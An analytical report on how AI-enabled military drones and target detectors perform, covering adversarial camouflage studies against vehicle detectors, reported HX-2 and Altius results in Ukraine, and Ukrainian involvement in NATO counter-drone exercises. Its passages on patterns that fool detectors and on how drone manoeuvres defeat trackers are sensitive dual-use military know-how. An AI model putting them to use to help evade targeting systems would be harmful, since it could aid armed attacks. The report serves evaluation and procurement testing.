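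Patterns that fool a detector can also attract people's attention. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs clothing to hide soldiers from drones, identifies this as an obstacle to using such patterns in the field. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to avoid this problem by making the vehicle resemble its surroundings. The team, which included US Army researchers, edited photographs taken from the ground and from directly above, and reduced a standard detection score by more than 38%. One version copied the area right around the vehicle. A moving truck would need constant repainting to match each new place, so a second version used features common to the whole scene.

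A useful test has to cover many directions, because the driver can't choose where the drone comes from. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) rendered a vehicle from 1,440 directions, using eight elevations between 0 and 60 degrees and turning the view two degrees at a time. That is too many to fly at any test range, but a simulation could identify the few dozen worth checking with a real drone.

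The best experimental evidence on retraining comes from a study of ordinary military camouflage by the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle in infrared as well as visible light. The detector's score, which reflects both correct labels and well-placed boxes around the vehicles, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100.

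Next they had an image-editing model paint camouflage onto the training photographs and retrained the detector with 1,080 of the edited pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, and the score on plain vehicles did not fall. This supports Humphreys's expectation that retraining helps, but the detector still did much worse on camouflaged vehicles than on plain ones. Real photographs of the new camouflage might have helped more.

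Stein and colleagues also tried laying black bars across the training pictures, which raised the score to 62.6. The bars look a little like the stripes on the Russian trucks and nothing like a net, but they forced the detector to recognise vehicles from the parts still visible. If that also works against paint, developers could make a model less vulnerable to patterns the Russians haven't tried yet.

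The method worked less well for multispectral camouflage. The image editor could not depict it accurately without examples, and training on its attempts lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers gave the editor 14 examples, the score reached 76.5, though differences this small could be chance. The photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was usually easy to see and the hard part was telling a Leopard 2 tank from an M1A2 tank. A drone a kilometre away first has to find the vehicle.

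### What the 70% figure leaves out

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credits the DELTA detector with finding 70% of enemy targets, but it gives no false-alarm rate and does not mention decoys. A detector with that 70% rate could ignore most decoys or mistake them for real vehicles as often as it finds real ones.

Imagine a field with 20 real vehicles and 60 decoys. Each detector below finds 70% of the real vehicles, which is 14.

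| Share of decoys flagged | Decoys flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 56 | 25% |
| 35% | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| 10% | 6 | 20 | 70% |

In the first row, a quarter of the alarms are real, the same as the share of real vehicles in the field. The detector can find things that look like vehicles, but it is no better than chance at telling which are real. In the last row, the detector is very useful, yet the ministry could truthfully publish the same 70% figure for both rows.

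The figure may also leave out the best-hidden vehicles, because someone had to count the targets in the videos to calculate a percentage. Suppose there were 100 vehicles, but camouflage hid 30 of them from both the people counting and the software. If the detector found 49 of the other 70, the ministry would report a rate of 70%, when the real rate was 49%. A tester on a range can avoid this error by placing the vehicles and recording their positions before the drone takes off.

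How much harm false alarms do depends on whether an operator checks them. If each check takes 20 seconds, an operator spends 14 minutes on decoys with the detector in the first row and two minutes with the one in the last row. If drones attack every alarm without an operator's check, the first detector sends 42 drones into decoys in order to attack 14 real vehicles. At $5,000 per drone, the ones that hit decoys would cost $210,000.

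## How have allied AI drones performed at the Ukrainian front?

The HX-2, a one-way attack drone from the Munich company Helsing, has the best-known front-line record of any allied AI-enabled drone. It weighs 12 kilograms and has a top speed of 220 kilometres an hour and a claimed range of up to 100 kilometres. When Helsing (2024) announced the drone, it promised that AI would make it resistant to electronic warfare. In one Ukrainian trial, most of the drones failed to take off. Published accounts of the HX-2's problems do not attribute them to decoys or camouflage.

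Germany pays for Ukraine's Helsing drones. The first contract, from 2024, was for 4,000 HF-1s, a simpler model that Helsing built with a Ukrainian manufacturer. About half had arrived when the two sides began converting the rest of the order to the HX-2.

### The German presentation

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg described an internal presentation from Germany's defence ministry, dated 20 November 2025. According to Kyiv Post, the presentation said that only 25% of Helsing's HX-2 drones launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. The HX-2 and Helsing's HF-1 were both supposed to have AI for midcourse guidance, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance, but the presentation listed the components for all three as missing. About 40% of the HF-1 shipments were still in Ukraine's inventory.

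Bloomberg also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones had performed. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that three of these people said jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators. Three sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult. Kyiv Post doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 25% could mean one drone in four or 25 in 100.

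A spokeswoman for the German ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. A unit reporting to General Gunter Schneider, head of the ministry's armed forces department, had compiled it. It is therefore a working document by officials who were well placed to know, but Germany has never officially adopted its figures. Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation, denied that many HX-2s failed at take-off, and told the Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified" (The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*).

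### Five hits in fourteen

The German newspaper WELT obtained a different document, which Ukraine had sent to the German ministry. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, the document recorded that the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases (35.7%). With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 65%.

WELT found that most of the causes were unrelated to Russian air defences. The video was unstable, and rigid touch controls pushed operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost more drones on the way. Defence24 blames Russian jamming for the low hit rate, but most of the faults it lists are in the drone. Jamming or a poor radio could have caused the unstable video, and a pilot can't easily tell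 which.

Multiplying the two figures to get an overall HX-2 hit rate of 9% (25% of 35.7%) is unreliable, because WELT's 14 cases may already include failed launches and the two trials may have used different batches of drones.

Officials and company representatives replied that the 14 cases reflected an earlier configuration. Helsing also said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, and that the unit in the latest front-line tests wanted over 1,000 more (Chomsky, in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). The soldiers presumably find the drone useful if they are asking for more, although Germany pays for the drones and the figure comes from the seller. Helsing could be right about the requests and Bloomberg about the pause in orders, because a unit's request is not a government order.

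The company also argued that the HX-2 had hit close to 100% of its targets in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. If both that figure and WELT's are accurate, those tests were a very poor guide to the drone's performance at the front. The drones in the tests may also have carried software that the ones in Ukraine lacked.

### What the crews reported in 2026

Deutsche Welle's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a mission near Pokrovsk in March, when a reporter from the German broadcaster joined an HX-2 crew. The crew had picked the day for its clear weather. The motor failed to start on the first attempt because the drone had trouble connecting with its ground station, which a sergeant said happened occasionally. The second launch worked, but then clouds came over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew aborted the mission. On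 the next deployment, which the reporter did not attend, the crew hit a truck, and a reconnaissance drone filmed it.

The crew's commander, call sign "Black", said that the HX-2 could identify targets by itself and, once the pilot had confirmed one, fly on without the pilot. This suggests that Helsing had by then installed two of the three missing functions. It is harder to tell whether it had installed the third, midcourse guidance, because a pilot would struggle under cloud either without such software or with software that needed to see the ground.

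Black also said that the HX-2 couldn't tell whether a target had already been destroyed and that, like most drones, it was vulnerable to electronic warfare. The soldiers had found other shortcomings that they would not make public. They were willing to keep using the HX-2, partly because the HF-1 had also started badly but went on to hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk after Helsing responded to their complaints.

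Later reports are more favourable but poorly documented. In a video from the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. DraftIDF does not give the number of flights. Helsing, which makes the HX-2, told DW that the drone had not yet flown at the front in sufficient numbers for a fundamental assessment.

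In October an industry source told Janes that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). That fits Helsing's earlier statement only if most of the flights took place after the spring. The source referred to "our end-users", which suggests an interest in selling the drone. Analysts at Defense Express warned that the claims were hard to verify, according to *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* ("An alternative to Starlink or a marketing ploy"; 24 Канал, 2026).

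Janes attributes the growing demand for the HX-2 to its having its own radio link, which has little to do with AI but let it reach targets that other drones could not. Many Ukrainian drones depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service, which Russia was jamming around Donetsk. SpaceX had also set a speed limit of about 160 kilometres an hour for moving terminals.

### Which faults would a test of the AI alone have found?

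An adversarial test tries to make a system fail. Engineers can run one on a drone's AI in a laboratory by feeding the software pictures of decoys, painted trucks or bad weather and recording its mistakes. This kind of laboratory test would not have revealed most of the HX-2's reported faults.

| Fault | Where the report comes from | Would a test of the AI alone find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Catapult failures | Bloomberg's sources | No |
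| Poor connection with the ground station | DW | No |
| Unstable video | WELT's document | No |
| Rigid touch controls | WELT's document | No, it takes a pilot |
| Fixed camera without zoom | Defence24 | Only with pictures from the drone's own camera |
| Jammed link to the operator | Bloomberg's sources | No, but it could show whether the software copes without the link |
| Missing AI functions | German presentation | Only if the engineers take the software from a delivered drone |
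| Trouble navigating under cloud | DW | Perhaps, if software was doing the navigating |
| Cannot recognise a destroyed target | DW | Yes, with pictures of wrecks |

Missing AI functions are the easiest fault to overlook. If a company sends its newest AI model to a laboratory but ships drones without it, the model can pass every test and soldiers will still not have it. An inspector who checked the delivered drones would find the problem in an afternoon.

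Missing software also makes drones more vulnerable to jamming, because a drone without terminal guidance needs its radio link all the way to the target. If a test range recorded only "lost to jamming", engineers would work on the radio, when installing the promised software might have saved many of the drones.

Problems early in the flight limit what better AI can achieve. If a unit takes 100 drones to the front but only 25 launch, an 80% success rate gives 20 hits. Raising the software's success rate to 95% would add about four hits, while fixing the catapult so that 90 drones launch would add 52 at the original 80% rate.

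In September 2026, Ukraine ran a trial that tested little besides drones' AI guidance. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням* ("The defence ministry and Brave1 held a large-scale trial of drones with AI guidance"), each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controller. Six of the seven participating companies passed and earned a recommendation for purchase. The article mentions no jamming or decoys.

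To pass, a drone had to score two hits in three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass 78% of the time. The trial could therefore screen out drones whose guidance barely worked, but it couldn't rank the six that passed. Its strength was that every company faced the same scenario, whereas the HX-2's results came from different ones.

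### The same drone on allied ranges

The HX-2 has continued to do well outside Ukraine. American and British soldiers flew it during the US Army's Project Flytrap in Lithuania in May 2026, and it hit 15 of 17 targets under electronic warfare, according to RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said it could find and track targets "and fly even under jamming" (Grosswald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*). Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" over three weeks, including against moving targets, in a European Defence Agency trial in Portugal that ended in October, with satellite navigation jammed throughout.

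The difference between 15 of 17 and WELT's 5 of 14 is too large to put down to luck, since a gap that wide would appear less than once in 100 times if the drone had the same true hit rate in both places. Helsing had months to improve the drone between the two counts, and Lithuania was also an easier place to fly. Measuring how much each contributed would require flying the same version in both places.

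The jamming in Lithuania and Portugal also needs a fuller description before anyone can compare it with jamming at the front. Jamming satellite navigation doesn't disrupt the operator's link to the drone, which was the weakness Bloomberg's sources reported, so a drone could score 100% in Portugal and still lose its video feed near Pokrovsk.

Germany kept to its plans to buy attack drones despite the January reports. The contracts set strict performance targets, according to Defence24. In the week of 9 November 2026, the Bundeswehr held live-fire tests of the HX-2 and the Virtus, a rival from the German start-up Stark, and both passed (Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. The trials covered only the final approach and the warhead, not the launch,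 the long flight or most of what had gone wrong in Ukraine. Neither drone has completed qualification, but the army plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with them in 2027.

### American drones

Anduril, an American defence technology company, has had similar trouble. Its Altius attack drones lost communication and missed their targets under Russian electronic warfare, and Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril says that its drones have hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both accounts could be true, because a drone can hit many targets and still fail too often for a unit to want it.

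Anduril had also sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost reconnaissance helicopters in 2022. DroneXL (2025) reports that one person told Reuters "everyone was having problems" with them under Russian jamming. The company's drones have also failed outside combat. In November 2025, two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests, one after diving 8,000 feet (Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*).

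Shield AI, the American maker of the V-BAT reconnaissance drone, has the better record. In a June 2024 test, its aircraft flew within 1,000 metres of jammers without being affected, the company's president, Brandon Tseng, told Defense One (GovExec (2024)). That distance is hard to interpret without knowing the jammers' power. Tseng said the test did not persuade American and NATO sceptics, because every earlier drone had failed in Ukraine. They insisted on a trial against the real enemy, he said. A Ukrainian operator later supported Tseng's account of success in battle. By July 2026 the company's technology was increasingly important to Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, according to CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* (2026).

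The Hornet, the American drone that Russian truck crews were trying to confuse with stripes, has flown far more often than any of these. 24 Канал reports that Ukraine launched over 10,000 in the summer of 2026, or more than 100 a day. The report gives no hit rate, but Ukraine would be unlikely to launch so many if they rarely worked.

### The Test in Ukraine scheme

Helsing and Anduril learned how their drones performed at the front after Ukraine had received them. Since July 2025, foreign companies have been able to find out earlier through Test in Ukraine, a scheme run by Ukraine's Brave1 programme. It covers drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and military AI. Companies can take part in the tests or hand the product to Brave1, which runs the trial and writes a report.

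Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation* describes the report sent to the company as a structured document with performance analytics and comments from soldiers. The first participant, the German manufacturer Diehl, brought a ground robot to a Third Assault Brigade training ground and received recommendations for adapting it.

By May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied to test their weapons and dozens were doing so, according to Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026). The standard trial takes place on a proving ground in conditions close to combat, and only some companies also receive data from the front. The British start-up Occam brought drone software that worked in early tests, but the European aircraft carrying it were poorly suited to the front. As with the HX-2, testing only the AI would have missed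 this problem. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, whose drones now carry its software.

The scheme's name can mislead buyers. Catarina Buchatskiy and Viktoriia Honcharuk of the Snake Island Institute warn in *Inside Ukraine’s Battlefield Innovation Loop* (2026) that "tested in Ukraine" may describe a drone that front-line units used and improved over several rotations, or one that a company flew once in a field outside Lviv and photographed with an officer. They suspect that some companies avoid testing in Ukraine because failure there is very visible and could hurt sales elsewhere. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said that the few companies that had tried "either learned a lot" or went home because they couldn't compete (Defense One, *Test your arms and gear in Ukraine, NATO’s military chief urges companies*, 2025).

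No published rule gives allied test centres the right to see the reports. A company can share a good report and withhold a bad one, so a buyer who reads only what companies volunteer will overestimate how well the systems perform. When the scheme began, Euronews (2025) reported that allied governments could also submit prototypes, in which case the government would presumably receive the report. A defence ministry could also require any bidder that has used the scheme to submit the full report, including the software version and the number of failed launches. No ally appears to have announced doing either.

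Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine* describes another option for companies, Ukraine's state-run Iron Range programme, which tests equipment on military ranges for free using an agreed method and issues an official expert conclusion. Foreign companies can apparently apply, subject to extra security checks. Because the method is fixed, allied testers would find these conclusions easier to compare across products than soldiers' comments. The agency also describes testing directly with combat units, but warns that the data collected may count as a state secret, which could stop a company from showing it to its own government.

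Ukrainian soldiers also use their personal phones to review equipment they buy through Brave1's online market, and the reviews go to the manufacturer. *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study by Columbia SIPA students for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, concluded that this system was "structurally incompatible" with current American classification practices. It recommended training American soldiers to write feedback with the proper security markings. The Ukrainian reviews would be very useful to allied testers because soldiers have no reason to leave out repeated failures, such as a catapult that keeps jamming.

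## How have Ukrainians changed the simulated enemy in allied exercises and trials?

Ukrainians also use their experience to help play the enemy on allied ranges. At three NATO counter-drone events in 2026, experts from JATEC helped plan the attacks, and at two of them they supervised crews flying the attacking drones. Such advice is publicly documented for exercises and experiments, but no ally appears to have published a case in which it changed a test used to decide whether to buy an AI-enabled system.

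### NATO's counter-drone series

The three events belong to the Layered Counter-UAS (uncrewed aircraft system) Initiative, or LCI-X, in which allies and companies test defences against drones for NATO's eastern flank. The series runs in three-month cycles, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026). Russia took about three months to remove the V2U's modem, so the organisers could in principle update the simulated enemy about as fast as the real one changes.

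The series began in April with Crucible 1-26, part of the exercise Eastern Phoenix 26 on Romania's Black Sea coast. About 500 people tried out roughly 215 systems, including radars, acoustic detectors and jammers. Allied Command Transformation controlled the attacking drones, which mimicked Russian tactics and equipment. Some flew over the sea in patterns meant to simulate a swarm (NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Experimentation to Capability*, 2026). JATEC advised the red team on its scenarios, and the defenders used jamming, spoofing, interceptors and machine guns against the drones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *JATEC helped integrate Ukrainian battlefield scenarios into NATO exercises*).

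NATO joined the 215 systems into one defensive "cell" and assessed how well the whole cell worked, rather than each system separately. If a drone got through, that result alone would not show whether a radar missed it, tracking software lost it or a jammer had no effect. Someone deciding whether to buy the tracking software would need to know which of these had happened.

JATEC's experts had a larger role in Crucible 2-26, held in Finland in June with about 10 companies. They helped write the red team's scenario for fixed-wing and FPV drones and directly supervised the FPV crews, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *NATO tests a new counter-drone system using Ukraine's combat experience*. The defenders detected and tracked the drones but intercepted them only virtually.

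A virtual interceptor's hit rate depends on its programmers' assumptions. *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe's counter-drone journey* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes late-May demonstrations of real interceptors, some of which missed, at Sēlija, a Latvian training area with a NATO range for uncrewed systems. An interceptor from the Latvian company Eraser failed on its first attempt, and the target came back unharmed. Nordic Air Defense's Kreuger 100 hit its target on two of three attempts. Origin Robotics' Blaze hit its target in light rain. It uses radar to find a drone and computer vision to close in and follow it, and an operator decides whether to detonate the warhead. The target came from another Latvian company, and Ruitenberg does not report any Ukrainian role in choosing how it flew.

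The Finnish event also exposed equipment to real electronic interference. Captain Joe Pisoni, the director of LCI-X, said in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Advances Counter-UAS Integration Through LCI-X Crucible 2-26 in Finland* (2026) that the organisers used spoofing and jamming "to our advantage". Real interference makes the trial more realistic, but when it comes from outside the range it can change from hour to hour. A company that did badly one day may have met stronger jamming than one that did well the next. Engineers could allow for this by recording the signals throughout the trial.

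Ukrainian influence on the simulated enemy is clearest at Crucible 3-26, part of the exercise Baltic Trust 26 in Latvia in August. Ukrainian experts helped design the event beforehand and adjust the drones' flight parameters. During the event, they monitored and coordinated the opposing crews so that they kept strictly to their flight plans and threat profiles (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *JATEC's Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*). The ministry does not give the old or new parameters, so it is unknown whether the adjusted drones flew faster, lower or differently in some other way.

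NATO's communications agency evaluated detection speed, tracking continuity and data accuracy throughout Baltic Trust and gave the companies feedback (NCIA, 2026), but it has published no figures. Attendance is also uncertain. The ministry counts more than 1,000 participants, while Ukraine's General Staff counted about 650, according to Euromaidan Press' *650 participants from 24 countries* (2026). The larger figure may include people from a wider set of activities.

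BlackTalon, one of the systems on trial in August, combined its own sensor data with data from six other companies. Its maker says it succeeded. Unmanned Airspace's *BlackTalon C-UAS tested at NATO layered air defence exercise* (2026) notes that taking part does not amount to NATO endorsement. The crew had to raise the sensors above pines more than 30 metres tall, which shows why the height of an attacking drone matters.

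### What a flight profile does to a sensor

A flight profile describes how fast and how high a drone flies, how it manoeuvres, and how many others fly with it. Together these determine how long defenders have to detect the drone and act.

Sēlija's range is a clearing 2 kilometres square, surrounded by pine forest. Suppose a camera stands on a 5-metre mast in the middle, 1 kilometre from trees 30 metres tall. Its lowest line of sight over the treetops rises 25 metres for every kilometre. A drone flying straight towards it at height *h* therefore comes into view at a distance of

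(*h* − 5) ÷ 0.025 metres.

| Height | Speed | Distance at which it appears | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 200 km/h | 3.8 km | 68 seconds |
| 50 m | 200 km/h | 1.8 km | 32 seconds |
| 50 m | 400 km/h | 1.8 km | 16 seconds |

A crew that flies at 100 metres because it feels safer than 50 gives the defenders twice as long to respond. If the defenders need 20 seconds for each drone and can deal with only one at a time, they can stop three that arrive together in the first row of the table, one in the second and none in the third. The same equipment could look excellent or useless depending on a few numbers in the flight plan.

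Manoeuvres affect automated trackers most. Many trackers predict a drone's next position by assuming that it will keep its speed and direction, then search near that point. An FPV that swerves with an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice gravity, is 10 metres from the predicted point after one second and 40 metres after two (half the acceleration times the square of the time). A tracker that searches within 25 metres will keep tracking the drone with a new measurement every second, but lose it with one every two seconds. Either interval would work against a drone flying in a straight line.

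Holding the crews to fixed profiles makes it fairer to compare two defensive systems, because both face the same attack, but the simulated enemy then doesn't react to the defence. A Russian pilot who loses three drones to a jammer on one side of a wood will try the other side. An ally could have the crews fly fixed profiles first, to compare the systems, and then attack however they like, to test the systems against an enemy that reacts. The ally would still have to check the profiles against recordings of real Russian drones.

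The accounts of the first three events also don't mention attacking drones that recognised targets or finished an attack on their own. Crews flew the FPV drones in Finland, so jamming them is weak evidence of how well a jammer would work against a Molniya that has already locked on. Ukrainians may have advised on this privately, but the public record doesn't show that the simulated enemy has drones as capable as those Russia now mass-produces.

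### The autumn event in Latvia

Crucible 4-26 took place in October 2026 at two Latvian training areas, Sēlija and Ādaži, alongside NATO experiments with digital networks and targeting. Nearly 100 companies from over 20 countries took part, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026) ("NATO's largest new-technology experiment so far takes place in Ādaži and Sēlija"). Shephard's *NATO FUSE exercise plays out real-world scenario* reports that the closing event, NATO FUSE, included an attack by a drone swarm.

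*Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the interception of a target built to represent a Shahed-136. A thermal camera followed the target as it kept gliding and losing height after the interception. If a drone glides five metres forward for every metre it falls, one intercepted at an altitude of 1,000 metres will come down 5 kilometres further on. It could still hit a power station directly ahead, even though the defenders would be credited with an interception.

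The Shahed-136 is also the older, propeller-driven type, and a jet flying twice as fast would have given the defenders half as long to respond. Other targets at the event may have been faster, but success against the Shahed-136 doesn't show that a system can cope with the newer jets.

The experiments involved AI, but not mainly for steering drones. Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that NATO wanted to use AI to connect incompatible command systems and produce one shared picture of the battlefield. Jamming and decoys would affect such software indirectly, by causing missing or false sensor reports. A realistic simulated enemy would therefore have to fool several sensors at once to test whether the software detected conflicts between their reports.

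Ukrainians probably helped to prepare the attackers in October too. LCI-X bases its scenarios partly on lessons from JATEC, according to a May 2026 article by NATO Allied Command Transformation. But unlike for August, there seems to be no public description of what the Ukrainians did.

### Ukraine commands the enemy fleet

In September 2025 the Ukrainian navy went beyond advising and led the planning, coordination and command of the opposing force at REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger, two linked naval exercises off Portugal (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian Navy leads forces command in NATO exercises for the first time*). REPMUS is an annual Portuguese-led trial of uncrewed systems, and Dynamic Messenger is its NATO counterpart. Together they involved 24 nations and some 300 uncrewed platforms, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned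 systems* (2025).

Dee's *REPMUS 2024* reports that Ukrainian Magura V5 sea drones had already served in the simulated enemy force in 2024, along with Swedish ones. In 2025 the Ukrainians also decided how the whole force would fight and coordinated it through Ukraine's DELTA system, which carried the video from all of the force's uncrewed systems (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian combat system DELTA became primary command platform for combined multinational team*).

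The results became public in March 2026, when the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published participants' accounts. The red side reportedly won all five scenarios, including port protection and attacks on convoys, and "sank" at least one allied frigate (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has no large warships. It just sank NATO frigate in drills* (2026)). Odessa Journal's *Ukraine wins all 5 scenarios at NATO REPMUS 2025 Naval exercises* adds that the allies' detection systems missed fast uncrewed boats as they approached.

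A victory of this kind depends on the exercise's rules. If a ship counts as sunk when a boat comes within 500 metres, it loses even if its guns would have stopped the boat at 200. Captain Valter de Bulha Almeida of the Portuguese navy told Defense News' *Ukraine navy, a battle-tested force, plays enemy in NATO drone drill* (2025) that "the question is not who is winning", and that developing tactics mattered more. The detection failure is the more useful result for testers, because a crew that doesn't see a boat will have trouble under any scoring rule. To act on it, testers would need to know how far away the boats were, how high the waves were and which sensors were switched on, but none of that is public. Companies and navies could also try out AI at the exercise, but no published result shows how the red team's attacks affected it.

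It is also unclear how closely this enemy resembled Russia. Ukraine used sea drones and missiles to push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, so its navy is very good at a kind of attack that Russia has mostly suffered rather than carried out. A fleet that can survive a Ukrainian-led attack is probably better prepared for a Russian one, but testers who have to simulate Russian boats need evidence of how Russians use them.

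### Hedgehog 2025

The most dramatic claims come from Hedgehog 2025, an Estonian exercise held that May with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. *Ukraine's Drone Warfare Shows Two Battalions Could Be Wiped Out* (Litnarovych, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on it. Some of the Ukrainians at the exercise had come straight from the front. A Ukrainian-led team of about ten people mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 simulated strikes in about half a day. Another opposing unit, led by the Estonian Aivar Hanniotti, flew more than 30 drones over less than four square miles.

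The simulated enemy was the main user of AI in this exercise. The Ukrainians, playing the enemy, used DELTA's AI to identify targets and passed them to strike crews within minutes. No allied AI-enabled system appears to have been tested.

A rule or an umpire has to decide what damage a simulated strike would have done. If umpires counted every hit as a kill, but only one real hit in three would disable a vehicle, the count of 17 vehicles would fall to about six. The report's boldest claim, that the opposing side could "eliminate two battalions in a day", is even harder to check. Two mechanised battalions would normally have far more than 17 armoured vehicles, so the claim must include strikes by other teams, or count units as eliminated once they had lost too much to carry on.

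Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal of the Estonian Defence Forces said the aim was to create friction, stress and "cognitive overload" as soon as possible. This is a sensible way to train soldiers, but it can make the losses a poor forecast of a real battle. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* accepts that exercise outcomes are analytical rather than predictive, but argues that NATO's repeated losses in exercises with Ukrainians still point to gaps in how its forces fight.

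This argument is persuasive if the exercises used different rules and troops. If they shared a bias, such as defenders who couldn't jam freely because of nearby civilian aircraft, another loss would add little evidence. At Hedgehog, the evidence about hiding is stronger than the evidence about kills. One participant said the NATO battle group walked around undisguised and parked its tents and vehicles in the open, and Hanniotti's crews found vehicles easily. These observations don't depend on an umpire's rulings, but they are evidence about how soldiers behaved, not about a fault in any sensor or model.

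Ukrainian veterans also advise on exercises that don't require flying drones. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, they helped make Vistula Vanguard 26, a wargame that JATEC co-organised, more realistic. Ukrinform's *NATO-Ukraine JATEC joins major computer-assisted command-post exercise* describes the centre's part in another such exercise, STEADFAST DUEL 2025. A headquarters can learn from these events what to do when jamming begins, but not how a particular antenna or tracker will respond, because someone has to enter the effect of the jamming beforehand.

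### Trials after the Innovation Challenges

AI-enabled products are easiest to identify in the trials that followed NATO's Innovation Challenges, competitions that JATEC runs with Allied Command Transformation. Two of the 2025 challenges were held to find ways to stop guided aerial bombs and fibre-optic FPV drones. The selected products included AI guidance for interceptor drones from Alta Ares and an autonomous AI-enabled turret from the American company Sentradel.

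The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that field trials for the challenges took place in Ukraine, France and Poland, and that Alta Ares has confirmed successful combat engagements against Shaheds and two other types of Russian drone, the Gerbera and the SuperCam. Because these engagements were against real drones, they don't depend on how accurately a test target copies one. But the ministry doesn't say how many interceptions failed, so a buyer can't work out the success rate.

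Unlike combat, trials in France or Poland could show how often the Sentradel turret hits targets at each speed. If engineers measured this, they do not appear to have published the results. The ministry describes a process that runs from an idea through combat use to technical recommendations, but does not say which national testers receive them.

Mukhina (2026) reported in September, in *Ukrainian AI targeting module placed third among 60-plus entries in NATO contest*, that the module took third place in a challenge on denying airfields to an enemy. The ranking reflects the judges' opinion of the module and doesn't measure how often it finds its target under jamming.

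### Who receives the results?

| Event | Ukrainian part | AI-enabled system on trial | Results measured | Did they reach acquisition testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible 1-26 | Advised the red team | None named | Performance of the whole cell, no figures | Not shown |
| Crucible 2-26 | Helped write the attack, supervised FPV crews | AI in scope, none named | Systems evaluated, no figures | Not shown |
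| Crucible 3-26 | Adjusted flight parameters, supervised crews | None named | Detection, tracking and data accuracy, no figures | Feedback to companies |
| Crucible 4-26 and NATO FUSE | Probably advice | AI for joining command systems | No figures found | Buyers invited |
| REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger 2025 | Commanded the opposing force | AI on trial, none named | Wins and a "sunk" frigate | Not shown |
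| Hedgehog 2025 | Led a drone team | None named on the allied side | Simulated strikes and losses | Not shown |
| Vistula Vanguard 26 | Advised on realism | None named | Not shown | Not shown |
| Innovation Challenge trials | Helped run the competitions through JATEC | Alta Ares guidance, Sentradel turret | Trials held, no figures | Recommendations, recipients not named |

The entry for Finland is based on a call for participants from the NATO Innovation Range (2026), which described the campaign as evaluating AI, counter-drone and connectivity technology.

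NATO FUSE had the closest link to equipment buyers. NATO (2026) aimed the published programme at procurement authorities and national armament directors, and promised them the "operational evidence" they needed to decide on adoption. Watching an interception is useful to an armament director, but a tester would also want to see the failed attempts and the flight profile used in each. Latvia's defence procurement centre gave feedback on an earlier NATO experiment with four Ukrainian officers from JATEC, according to Allied Command Transformation. This documents a link to a buyer, but doesn't show that the buyer changed a test.

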